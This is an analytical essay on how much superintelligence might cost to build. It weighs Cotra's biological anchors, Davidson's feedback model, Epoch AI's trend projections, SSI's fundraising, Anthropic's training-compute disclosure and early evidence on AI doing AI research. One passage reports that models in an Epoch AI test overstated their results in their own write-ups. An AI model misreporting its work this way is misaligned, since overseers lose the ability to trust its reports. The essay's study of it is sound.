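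Cotra's forecast went wrong on algorithmic efficiency. She assumed gains of about 30% a year, but the measured gain was about 200%, a tripling, according to Scott Alexander's review in Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which used figures John Crox compiled from Epoch AI's data. Her main evidence was a study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she thought a broad capability would be harder to improve than a narrow benchmark. Later research found that progress is faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 image classifier had become an easy task.

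She had warned readers that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on the other three main parts. The error compounds, so after six years, tripling annually gives about 150 times the efficiency that 30% annual growth does. A price for 2026 based on her rate would therefore be about 150 times too high, even if the rest of the model were correct.

Effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grew 10.7-fold a year rather than the expected 3.6-fold, mainly because algorithmic efficiency improved faster than forecast, with a smaller error in the forecast of compute growth. By 2022 Cotra had moved her median forecast earlier, to 2040, and Astral Codex Ten supposes that it is now earlier still.

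Her range of dates was always wide. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives the chance of transformative AI by 2036 as 2% on her conservative inputs, 18% on her best guesses and 45% on her aggressive ones. Other people's inputs change the result just as much. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that her model gave about a 35% chance by 2070 when run on the superforecasters' numbers, although the superforecasters had said 3.8% when asked directly. The exercise kept her compute requirement, which they would probably have rejected.

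### Models in which AI helps to pay for itself

Cotra assumes that AI itself doesn't change how fast costs fall. Tom Davidson, then a colleague of hers, published a model in January 2023 that drops this assumption. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that can do about a fifth of all cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. In his model, the partly capable systems speed up research on algorithms and chips, and their success attracts more investment.

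As an invented example, suppose that the first system costs $1 billion to train and that a second system, capable of full automation, needs 10,000 times as much effective compute. With no further progress, the second system would cost $10 trillion. If the first system helped researchers make effective compute 100 times cheaper, the second would cost $100 billion, which investors might well pay after seeing the first one earn money. If effective compute became only ten times cheaper, investors would have to provide $1 trillion.

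The price of full automation depends on how much unfinished AI systems help to build their successors, which nobody could measure in 2023. Davidson's model included this feedback, which moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten. But it used the same slow rate of algorithmic progress as the earlier forecast. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, the date became 2030.

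The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, takes feedback much further. Its fictional leading company, OpenBrain, has spent about $100 billion on data centres by late 2025 and will soon be able to train a model with 10²⁸ FLOP. At today's rents, that training run would cost about $22 billion. OpenBrain's models then automate most of its research, and superintelligence arrives around late 2027. In this scenario, one company builds ASI after spending a few hundred billion dollars, most of it on chips that also serve customers.

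*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the scenario, had praised Cotra's framework. By its account, his main change was to replace the biology with his own estimates of the compute required. That removes the strangest part of her model, but his compute requirement is still a judgement.

The project has since changed its dates more than once. Before November 2026, even its most optimistic forecaster gave only a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. Everyone who wrote that month's update now thinks it will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. If they are right, less money should have been spent by the time it arrives,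 because budgets will have had less time to grow.

GATE, an economic model that Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI published in 2025, works in the opposite direction. It takes the benefits of automation as given and calculates how much the world should invest to get them. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, reports that in GATE, if a large enough training run can automate all work, the best level of investment soon rises to double-digit percentages of world output.

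Ten per cent of the world's output is now about $12 trillion a year, more than four times Gartner's forecast for all AI spending in 2026. This is the largest sum any of these models implies, and it measures how much it would be worth paying for automation, which could be far more than automation would cost. The result also assumes that a big enough training run is certain to work. Real investors can't be sure of this, and one who gave the run a one-in-five chance of success would presumably want to spend much less.

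### Extending a trend to 2030

Epoch AI's projection for 2030 extends the trend in training compute and doesn't estimate how much any capability requires. The training compute of leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If that continues, the largest models of 2030 will take about 10²⁹ FLOP to train, a thousand times as much as the leading models when Epoch published the projection, and the cluster that trains them will cost about $200 billion.

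Separate data on AI supercomputers support the second figure. Epoch AI found that the hardware cost of leading supercomputers had grown 1.9-fold a year since 2019. xAI's Colossus, the most expensive in June 2025, used more than $7 billion of hardware. At that growth rate, the cost would reach about $175 billion after five more years.

The $200 billion would pay for the whole machine. A training run that used all of it for two months of its three-year life would use up about $11 billion of its value. Epoch AI expects the amortised cost of developing one model to be "billions of dollars" by then, but extrapolating its figures for past growth gives a higher cost. Training costs had reached hundreds of millions of dollars and were growing 2.5-fold a year. Five years of that growth from $300 million gives about $29 billion. If costs only double each year, as they have since GPT-4, the result is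 nearer $10 billion.

The projection of 10²⁹ FLOP already looks demanding. Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A company starting from 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 would have to increase its training compute more than fivefold every year to reach 10²⁹ in 2030.

The trend does not link $200 billion to superintelligence. Epoch AI wrote that it was unclear how much more scaling AGI would need, or whether it would also require new algorithms. It said scaling had not yet brought much improvement on some tasks, such as proving a substantial new theorem without human help, though it thought AI might manage this before 2030. AI systems have since done so several times, long before anyone trained a model with 10²⁹ FLOP, so the capability needed much less than the machine the trend leads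 to.

Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* works in the opposite direction, from a budget to the amount of computing it would buy. At its peak the Apollo programme took about 0.8% of US output, which would be about $244 billion a year today. Three years of spending at that level, or $732 billion, would buy enough H100 chips for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is nearly 6,000 times GPT-4's training compute, and about two years ahead of the trend. A government could use this estimate to plan its purchases, but not to tell whether the result would be superintelligent.

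Some forecasters extend a trend in capability instead. They measure an AI system's *time horizon*, the length of the software tasks it can complete, based on how long those tasks take a person. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon at 50% reliability doubled every seven months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that growing compute probably drove much of this. Using OpenAI's projection of its future compute, the paper estimates that AI would reach month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than if the trend simply continued. Anyone who takes a date from the capability trend and multiplies the years until then by today's spending is therefore relying on a date that assumes spending will keep growing as it did.

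### How far one wrong input moves the price

The formula only multiplies and divides its terms, so a tenfold error in any one of them changes the answer tenfold. The table prices several compute requirements at 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the middle estimate for a rented H800.

| FLOP required with today's methods | No further gain in algorithms | Hundredfold gain | Thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
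| 10²⁸ | $22 billion | $220 million | $22 million |
| 10³⁰ | $2.2 trillion | $22 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 10³² | $220 trillion | $2.2 trillion | $220 billion |
| 10³⁴ | $22,000 trillion | $220 trillion | $22 trillion |

If superintelligence requires 10³⁰ FLOP, its estimated cost could be $2.2 trillion or $2.2 billion, depending on whether the estimate assumes that algorithms will become a thousand times more efficient. That gain would take a little over six years if efficiency triples every year, or 26 years at the 30% a year that Cotra expected.

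The compute requirement is the most uncertain input. Plausible differences in rent and utilisation change the price of a given run by a factor of about five. The rate of algorithmic progress matters little over one year but can change the result several thousandfold over ten. The median requirements in Cotra's table differ by a factor of ten trillion, and no improvement in the other two inputs could make up for that.

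The models were built to forecast dates, and errors of this size matter less for dates than for prices. If chips become 1.3 times cheaper and algorithms three times better each year, the cost of a given result falls almost fourfold a year. A tenfold error in the requirement then moves the date by less than two years but changes the price in any given year tenfold. Astral Codex Ten can reasonably argue that the choice among Cotra's time horizons hardly matters on a scale of twelve powers of ten, but the same choice would change a budget from billions to trillions.

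The formula's use of a single number for the gain in efficiency may also be a mistake. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes algorithms that become more useful as training runs grow. A new method might halve the computing needed in a tiny experiment of 10¹⁵ FLOP and cut it a thousandfold at 10²⁵. If most progress comes from a few methods like this, as a 2025 paper it cites argues, then gains measured on small models are a poor guide to a run of 10³⁰ FLOP. The efficiency term would then depend on the requirement, so a forecaster couldn't estimate the two separately.

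### Can anyone estimate the requirement?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of AI, rejected Cotra's method because he didn't trust the anchors and expected some new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* agrees with him and explains why careful arithmetic can't make up for a bad input.

It compares the report with a rough estimate of the number of car dealerships in the United States. When you multiply five guesses that are each wrong by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel, so the answer is usually wrong by a factor of about five. This works for dealerships because people know roughly how often they buy a car. If nobody has any idea what one of the inputs is, that guess can be wrong by any amount, and good guesses for the other four don't help.

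On this view, averaging six anchors just hides the problem, because an average helps only if the method that produced the anchors was sound. The post's main example is the evolution anchor, in which nematodes do more than 90% of the computing even though the thinking of individual worms had no bearing on how humans evolved. David Roodman had made a related complaint in April 2020 in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, his review of a draft. He objected mainly to the draft's "ecumenical" approach, which gave some weight to every hypothesis.

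Astral Codex Ten replies that the odd anchors made little difference, because the highest and lowest cancel out and a model with only the medium-horizon hypothesis gives almost the same dates. That is a fair defence of the result but a weak defence of the method. If one hypothesis determines the dates, the forecast depends on whether that hypothesis is right, and the other five provide no evidence about it.

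Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, used the anchors more cautiously on his blog, Cold Takes. He accepted that nobody would build transformative AI by the brute-force method the report assumes, but argued that the world would probably go, within a century, from too little computing to run a model the size of a brain to more than even conservative estimates call for. Used this way, the anchors are rough limits that can be informative about a date, but they place the price only somewhere between a sum that companies now spend every month and one larger than the world economy.

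The better argument for such models is that other people can find their mistakes, and two people who disagree about the result can find the input they disagree about. Cotra introduced her model in *Draft report on AI timelines* and warned that many of its inputs were uncertain. In the discussion under the post, a reader compared it to a climate model. Someone who thinks that data will hold AI back more than compute can still use Cotra's model by raising the requirement and replacing the rate of algorithmic progress with a rate for gathering data.

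Cotra published every number in her forecast, so Crox could show which were wrong, replace them and get a new date. Nobody could do that with Son's $9 trillion figure. After a detailed critique of its model of how fast AI's time horizon would grow, the AI 2027 team likewise argued that even a flawed model lets others see the reasoning and build on it.

But the inputs Crox corrected were growth rates, which researchers can measure year by year. They have no such measurement of the requirement. With better growth rates, Davidson's model gave a date of 2030, which Astral Codex Ten notes is what many people now expect. That agreement doesn't confirm the requirement, because if it were a thousand times too high or too low, the date would move by about five years and still look reasonable, but the price would be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

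Other ways of estimating the requirement have been no more certain. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* has the same structure as Cotra's, but bases the requirement on measurements of how language models improve with scale instead of on brains. It gives a high chance of transformative AI by 2050. Epoch AI has since written that the estimates based on brains and evolution varied greatly, and that the amount of compute AI would need for any cognitive task is very uncertain.

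The evaluation group METR (2026) has proposed a measure in dollars that needs no FLOP requirement. It compares what AI agents and human researchers achieve on the same budget. Agents currently do better on small budgets and people on large ones, and METR calls the budget at which they do equally well the "expenditure horizon". That budget should rise as agents improve, until eventually they do better on any budget. Researchers could then state the value of AI research directly, for example as the number of dollars of agent work it takes to make training 1% more efficient. That would replace one of the guesses in Davidson's model with a measurement, though only for agents that already exist.

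## Why do some founders and researchers expect it to cost far less?

Nobody has measured how much computing superintelligence requires, so the forecasts could be far too high. Ilya Sutskever is betting on that possibility with Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which he founded in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. He told Bloomberg that its "first product will be the safe superintelligence". Until then SSI has nothing to sell, so its investors have to pay for all of its research.

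Investors have put much more money into SSI since Sutskever explained his reasoning to Patel in November 2025, when the company had raised $3 billion. In July 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had invested in SSI and would supply chips that increase the company's compute tenfold, but did not disclose how much it invested. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (2026), cites The Economist's figures of $5 billion for that investment and $8 billion for everything SSI has raised. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts the total at $7 billion. The $1 billion difference probably comes from the earlier rounds, which Sutskever put at $3 billion and The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* at about $2 billion.

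Either total is less than Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

### How much of a rival's money goes on new ideas

Sutskever told Patel that this kind of comparison is misleading because much of what the large companies raise goes to inference for their customers. A company with a product also needs many engineers and salespeople, and its researchers spend part of their time on product features. The rest of the research budget is divided among many projects and several types of data, such as text, images and video. Once all of that is subtracted, he said, the difference "becomes a lot smaller".

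Suppose a rival spends $20 billion a year on compute. It uses a third to serve customers and half of the rest to improve its products, which leaves about $6.7 billion. If it splits that evenly among five lines of research, each gets about $1.3 billion. A company with no customers and one line of research could match that with a total compute budget of $1.3 billion a year.

Patel replied that OpenAI was reportedly spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, not counting inference, and that this was more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever answered that "it's a question of what you do with it", because other labs spread their compute over more work. Since Patel's figure already excludes inference, Sutskever's argument depends on how much of OpenAI's research is for products or spread over unrelated projects, and OpenAI has not published that breakdown.

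Anthropic's accounts weaken the point about inference. About two-thirds of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, an annual rate of nearly $12 billion, went on training, research and internal use. If SSI spread its $8 billion over four years, it would have $2 billion a year. That would match Anthropic's spending on new ideas only if they got about a sixth of the $12 billion. They could, since most research at a large laboratory improves the next model in small steps. But SSI also has to pay its staff out of the $2 billion, and Anthropic's budget is growing much faster.

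### What a small experiment can prove

Sutskever also argues from the history of the field. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that made neural networks popular, used two graphics chips. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, used 8 to 64 chips from 2017, and he estimated that 64 of those were worth about two of today's. In the 1990s researchers had good ideas, but their computers were too weak to demonstrate them convincingly. Now, he said, compute is plentiful enough that the field is short of ideas instead, and there are "more companies than ideas by quite a bit".

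Patel objected that researchers adopted the transformer because it kept working as they tested it at larger and larger scales, not because of its results on 64 chips, and Sutskever agreed. Patel asked how SSI would know which of 50 ideas was the next transformer.

Some evidence supports Patel's worry. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts the transformer's gain at 10- to 50-fold at large scale. Some other methods in the same analysis brought little benefit or made results worse, which Epoch took as support for the idea that certain advances "only really shine" when scaled up. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post on the sources of gains in language models, reports that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, also grows with scale. A researcher who compared the two only in tiny experiments would have underestimated the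 transformer and might have dropped it.

The same post describes an error that lasted until 2022. Developers had been using a poor rule for deciding how large to make a model relative to its training text, and switching to a better rule, called Chinchilla scaling, was a substantial improvement. The leading laboratories had been making this mistake with far more chips than SSI started with.

A company can still test many ideas on a limited budget if it discards most of them early. If a full-size training run costs $500 million, SSI could test 50 ideas at a hundredth of that scale for $5 million each, then the best five at a tenth of the scale for $50 million each, and finally do one full run. The first two stages would cost $250 million each and the whole programme $1 billion, so $3 billion would be enough. But if each idea needed ten attempts before it worked, the first stage would cost $2.5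 billion and the whole programme more than $3 billion. How often a good idea fails at first therefore matters as much as how many chips it takes to test it, and there is no reliable figure for either.

Finding an idea is also much cheaper than building the best system with it. The transformer cost very little to invent, but the hardware for GPT-4, which uses it, cost about $800 million. Sutskever accepted this when he told Patel that more compute helps "if you want to build the absolutely best system", especially once everyone is using the same approach. He also imagined AI running on continent-sized clusters.

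SSI's conduct fits that pattern. In November 2025 Sutskever said SSI had enough compute to prove that its ideas were correct. Eight months later he said in the NVIDIA announcement, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up." SSI would have had less reason to want ten times as many chips if it had expected to reach superintelligence on the ones it had.

If SSI spent all $5 billion of its new money on chips costing $50,000 each with their servers and network, it would get 100,000. At H800 speed and a utilisation of 0.25, they would take about seven weeks to do 10²⁶ FLOP, which is more computation than most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed. So SSI could probably afford a training run as large as a leading laboratory's, but it could not afford the experiments that such a laboratory does beforehand, which usually cost several times as much.

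### The brain as evidence for a missing idea

The most striking evidence for a low cost is the human brain, which learns from much less data than any AI system and runs on about 20 watts. Ajeya Cotra estimates that a brain does 10²⁴ FLOP of computation by age 32, which would now cost about $2.2 million. AI models trained with a hundred times as much, 10²⁶ FLOP, still learn new things far less readily than a person does. If some algorithm can learn as well as the brain with only the computation Cotra estimates, training a mind that can learn any job might cost about $2 million.

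Sutskever considered the objection that people start with an advantage because evolution prepared them. He thought this explained sight and movement well. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours partly because they can already see so well. But evolution had no time to prepare people for mathematics or programming, which are recent, and people learn those reliably too. He concluded that people "might have just better machine learning, period", and that their existence proves someone can build a machine that learns as well as they do.

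Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, has made a similar argument in posts on the forum LessWrong. He argues that much of the human brain runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has found yet, and he expects that once someone finds it, a small team with few chips could get to superintelligence quickly. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related point in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Humans can do far more than chimpanzees, even though the human brain is only three or four times as large and the two species separated only a few million years ago. He took this as a sign that modest improvements in a mind's design and size can have very large effects.

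The brain's low power use is less relevant to cost than it seems. Twenty watts over 32 years comes to about 5,600 kilowatt-hours, or $450 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. By Epoch AI's estimate, training Grok 4 took about 56,000 times as much electricity, yet electricity was only about a twentieth of the cost. An AI that used as little power as a brain would save its developer little money unless it also needed fewer chips.

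Whether it would need fewer chips depends on how much computing a brain does, which Sutskever called a possible "blocker". If neurons do a thousand times more than Cotra assumed, reproducing a lifetime of learning would cost $2.2 billion instead of $2.2 million, which is still cheap compared with most forecasts. Cotra's estimate would have to be about 100,000 times too low for the cost to reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

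Cotra's objection that someone would already have built such a system is a good argument against the view that existing methods will work with so little computing, but a much weaker one against Sutskever and Byrnes, who say we don't yet have the right method. If they are right, spending more compute on the wrong algorithm won't help.

The bigger weakness is that a brain shows only that a good algorithm exists, not what it would cost to find. Evolution's search took hundreds of millions of years, and human researchers have studied the brain for more than a century without extracting the algorithm. Sutskever told Patel that a system able to learn as well as a human was 5 to 20 years away, so he does not expect the search to be quick. Adding the cost of the search to the $2.2 million could give almost any total.

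A newly built learner would also need to be taught. It might be cheap to build and still be no better at medicine than a student. Sutskever expects different companies to specialise, each spending "a lot of compute" to become very good at one field. Copies of the learner could pool what they learn, which humans can't do, but running each copy would require paying for chips.

Sutskever has denied that scaling has stopped working, though his critics sometimes treat him as saying so. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he predicted that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference without transforming what AI can do. A run 100 times larger than one of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $22 billion. Three days after the interview, he clarified on X that progress would continue but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder,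 2025). Existing methods have continued to improve quickly since then, and AI systems have proved several famous theorems. That fits both his clarification and the opposite view, that scaling and many small improvements will be enough. We will learn which view is right only if progress stalls short of superintelligence or gets there without a new idea.

SSI says little about its idea. Sutskever has described it as research on "overlooked aspects of how the human brain functions", according to The Decoder. Globes reported in August 2026 that experts believed SSI had found a way for a model to change its internal numbers while it reads, so that it could keep learning after release. They thought this would reduce the advantage of scale. Globes did not name the experts, and its only first-hand account was a post on X by an academic who had used a model from a company the academic did not name.

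### Anthropic's statement on training compute

Better evidence that ideas can substitute for scale came from Anthropic, a company with plenty of chips. On 4 December 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. He also disclosed that most of the 2026 Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Some took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese report on his post.

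Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to limit the pace of AI by limiting *pre-training loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers usually lower this loss by using more compute and data. Kaplan compared several models' losses with their scores on Anthropic's in-house version of an Epoch AI index, which combines many benchmark results.

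| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Almost the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Almost the same | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Almost the same | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table, and its final run probably cost OpenAI hundreds of millions of dollars. It still scores 12 points below o3, whose loss is about the same as GPT-4o's. The difference came from reinforcement learning after pre-training, which made the models much better at code, science and long tasks. A score of 149 did not need a much larger pre-training run than GPT-4.5's, though before o1 appeared a forecaster could easily have assumed that it would.

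Reinforcement learning costs more per FLOP than pre-training, however, and *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* quotes him as saying, based on posts on Twitter, that companies were already spending more compute on it than on pre-training. If a run of 10²⁶ FLOP were half pre-training at a utilisation of 0.25 and half reinforcement learning at 0.10, it would cost about $390 million at $2 per chip-hour, compared with $225 million at 0.25 throughout.

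Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave more details the same day in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. He said that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms, but that compute remained an important basis for research. Since June, Anthropic has recommended that governments start regulating large developers' models at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute instead of 10²⁶, and McCandlish expected the change to bring more Claude models under the rules. That suggests some of them fall between the two thresholds, and at pre-training rates those models would cost roughly $22 million to $225 million each to train.

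McCandlish also thought that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he said he couldn't see their data. Anthropic benefits if people believe this, but here it was also arguing for a rule that would probably affect it more than most other developers.

The disclosure concerns training runs, each of which is a small part of what a laboratory spends. Cheap runs seem to result partly from expensive research, because a company finds better algorithms by testing many worse ones. A newcomer could train a comparable model for the price of the run only if it already knew which algorithms to use.

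*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models the rate of algorithmic progress as dependent on investment in compute, so progress slows when investment does. This assumption rules out a software breakthrough that needs no extra chips, and Sutskever would presumably reject it. The paper's evidence is that compute and AI's time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, but they would also have grown together if algorithms had improved for some other reason over the same years.

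### If AI does the research

The last argument for a low cost is that AI systems might do the research themselves. If they can, a laboratory could run a very large number of them day and night and find in months the algorithms that people would take decades to find. The developer could then reach superintelligence on a modest computing cluster. McCandlish expects that progress may speed up as AI does more of the research into algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much.

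AI has made research faster. METR studied Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that AI's own work probably caused most of the increase. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps build a better successor.) METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the published report, so outsiders can't check this finding. McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

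OpenAI has published comparable measurements. In September it announced that it had an automated research intern, which can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, and that it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that agents' estimated success rate had risen from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents were much better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at launching them (35%).

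Research with agents is expensive. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October at the prices customers pay, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 a year, more than the $330,000 that Cottier and colleagues assumed for a researcher's annual pay. The heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 a day, or nearly $6 million a year. OpenAI's own costs are presumably below its list prices, but a start-up without its own models would have to pay close to list price.

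Inventing a new method is harder than running experiments. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are poor evidence that they can invent one.

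Other tests have had similar results. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a contest in which Claude Fable 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol and other models ran their own experiments to try to improve a training method, without internet access. Some were much better than others at choosing experiments and interpreting noisy results, but none produced a fundamentally new method. In the two case studies behind AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents did all the engineering on research questions whose answers had not yet been published. The researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both resulting papers.

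All of these tests used models that are a few months old, and models improve quickly, so a score of 15% could become 100% within a year or two. The tests also cost little compared with what a laboratory could spend on agents if it thought they would find something important.

Even if AI did all the work of research staff, research might not become much cheaper, because chips are a large part of the cost. Staff accounted for less than a quarter of costs at MiniMax and Z.ai, so replacing every employee with free AI would save no more than that. If a project's time were split equally between staff work and waiting for experiments, AI that did the staff work instantly would halve the project's length, but the experiments would cost as much as before. OpenAI's researchers expect this kind of limit, and Help Net Security reports that compute could become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks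 diminish.

Large savings would have to come from AI that chooses better experiments than people do, and so needs fewer of them. Choosing experiments is the skill at which agents have done worst so far. In OpenAI's data for January to August 2026, agents rarely did high-level planning.

The futurist Ramez Naam doubts that AI improving AI will make progress accelerate out of control. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that this feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same. If he is right, automated research will lower the price of superintelligence steadily, as other improvements do. If he is wrong by a factor of ten, the first laboratory to automate its research might pay very little for the last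 steps. It would still have paid to reach that point, and the laboratories measuring a speed-up are Anthropic and OpenAI, which have budgets of tens of billions of dollars a year.

### Reading a price from the money raised

Sutskever's company, SSI, has no product, so some people have tried to infer his cost estimate from how he finances it. On the day SSI launched, Transformer's *Ilya Sutskever is betting on very cheap superintelligence* noted that "$100 billion or more" was a common estimate of the cost of the cluster needed to train AGI with existing methods. Because no start-up could raise that much without a plan for making money, Transformer concluded that Sutskever believed AGI would cost around $10 billion, and that ASI might follow for not much more because AGI could automate the research.

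The reasoning was sensible, but Sutskever had not given a price, and the $10 billion was Transformer's guess at what he believed. The guess was based partly on Aschenbrenner's forecast that the biggest clusters would cost $10 billion to $100 billion when AGI arrived. Transformer also suggested that Sutskever might expect superintelligence to cost more than $100 billion and hope for government money, or that he might have persuaded a technology giant "like Apple or Nvidia" to pay. It thought these explanations less likely because he would not want to give up control. Two years later, Nvidia became SSI's largest known investor. That doesn't prove Sutskever expected a high price all along, but it shows why his early fundraising was weak evidence that he expected a low one.

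The same reasoning can't produce a cost estimate from the wider group of new laboratories. According to Singh, The Economist counted 29 founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion in total. Fewer than 35% had a commercial product. The average is about $790 million each, but if SSI and Thinking Machines Lab are both among the 29, they account for $10 billion and the other 27 average less than $500 million. Not all of these companies are trying to build superintelligence. Thinking Machines, which Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, says it wants AI that extends human will and judgement, and it already sells a tool for customising models.

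A young company raises what it can, or what it needs for its next stage, and expects to raise more if the results are good. Recursive Superintelligence was four months old and had about 20 staff when it raised at least $500 million, according to The Decoder's *Self-improving AI startup Recursive Superintelligence pulls in $500 million*. Investor demand could have raised the total to $1 billion without changing the cost of the research. The company's concept of AI that improves itself without human involvement was still in the research phase, and nobody had tested it over long periods.

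Investors don't have to believe that their money is enough to build superintelligence, because others would pay for the next stage if the company succeeded. An investor who thought SSI had a 2% chance of becoming worth $2 trillion, and would otherwise be worth little, could justify valuing it at $40 billion, more than its reported valuation of $32 billion.

The amount a company has raised may also leave out most of its computing. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion, but it has an agreement with NVIDIA to deploy at least one gigawatt of NVIDIA's newest systems, starting in early 2027. A gigawatt of data centre cost $50 billion to $80 billion at 2025 prices, or 25 to 40 times what the company had raised, so others will have to finance most of it. Treating the $2 billion as the company's budget would understate the computing it expects to use, but adding the full cost of the gigawatt would overstate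 its research spending, because the systems will serve customers as well as train models.

An investor can also get its money back as revenue. Globes expects SSI to spend Nvidia's $5 billion investment on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia would then in effect get its SSI shares in exchange for hardware that costs it much less to make than SSI pays. If so, the $5 billion reflects how badly Nvidia wanted SSI to stop relying on Google's chips more than it reflects what superintelligence costs.

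If Sutskever's range of 5 to 20 years is right and SSI raises nothing more, it could spend its $8 billion at a rate of $1.6 billion a year over 5 years or $400 million a year over 20. Anthropic now spends $400 million on compute in about four days. Sutskever told Patel that SSI might give up its plan of going straight to superintelligence if it turned out to be a long way off, which would mean selling products first, as his rivals do.

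## Do falling prices mean that superintelligence will become cheap to build?

Sutskever's bet depends on a new idea, but there is a simpler argument that superintelligence will become cheap: chips get cheaper and methods improve, so ASI will cost less to build next year than it would today. Roman Yampolskiy, who directs the Cyber Security Laboratory at the University of Louisville, made this argument in 2025. He said that if superintelligence cost a trillion dollars today, it could cost $100 billion next year, and that one day someone could build it on a laptop.

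Yampolskiy was illustrating how a falling price works. His remark starts with "if", so it is not an estimate that ASI costs $1 trillion, and he gave no source for that figure or for the tenfold yearly fall.

Windows Central's *AI safety researcher says it's no longer a question of how long* reported a bolder claim he had made earlier about AGI. He said the better question was now "how much until AGI?", and that anyone who could buy enough compute could build it immediately. He admitted that the sum would be insane, enough to buy all the compute in the world, but gave no figure.

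The later remark depends on this earlier one. ASI has a price today only if present methods would produce it at some scale. If Sutskever is right that something important is missing, nobody could build ASI now at any price, so there is no starting price to divide by ten.

### Chips, methods, prices and the frontier

Several published rates are close to tenfold a year, which helps make the remark sound plausible, but they measure different things, and some have little to do with the cost of building a model.

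Chips improve the most slowly. Epoch AI divided the performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them. From 2023 to 2025, a dollar bought about 49% more performance each year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then nearly 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

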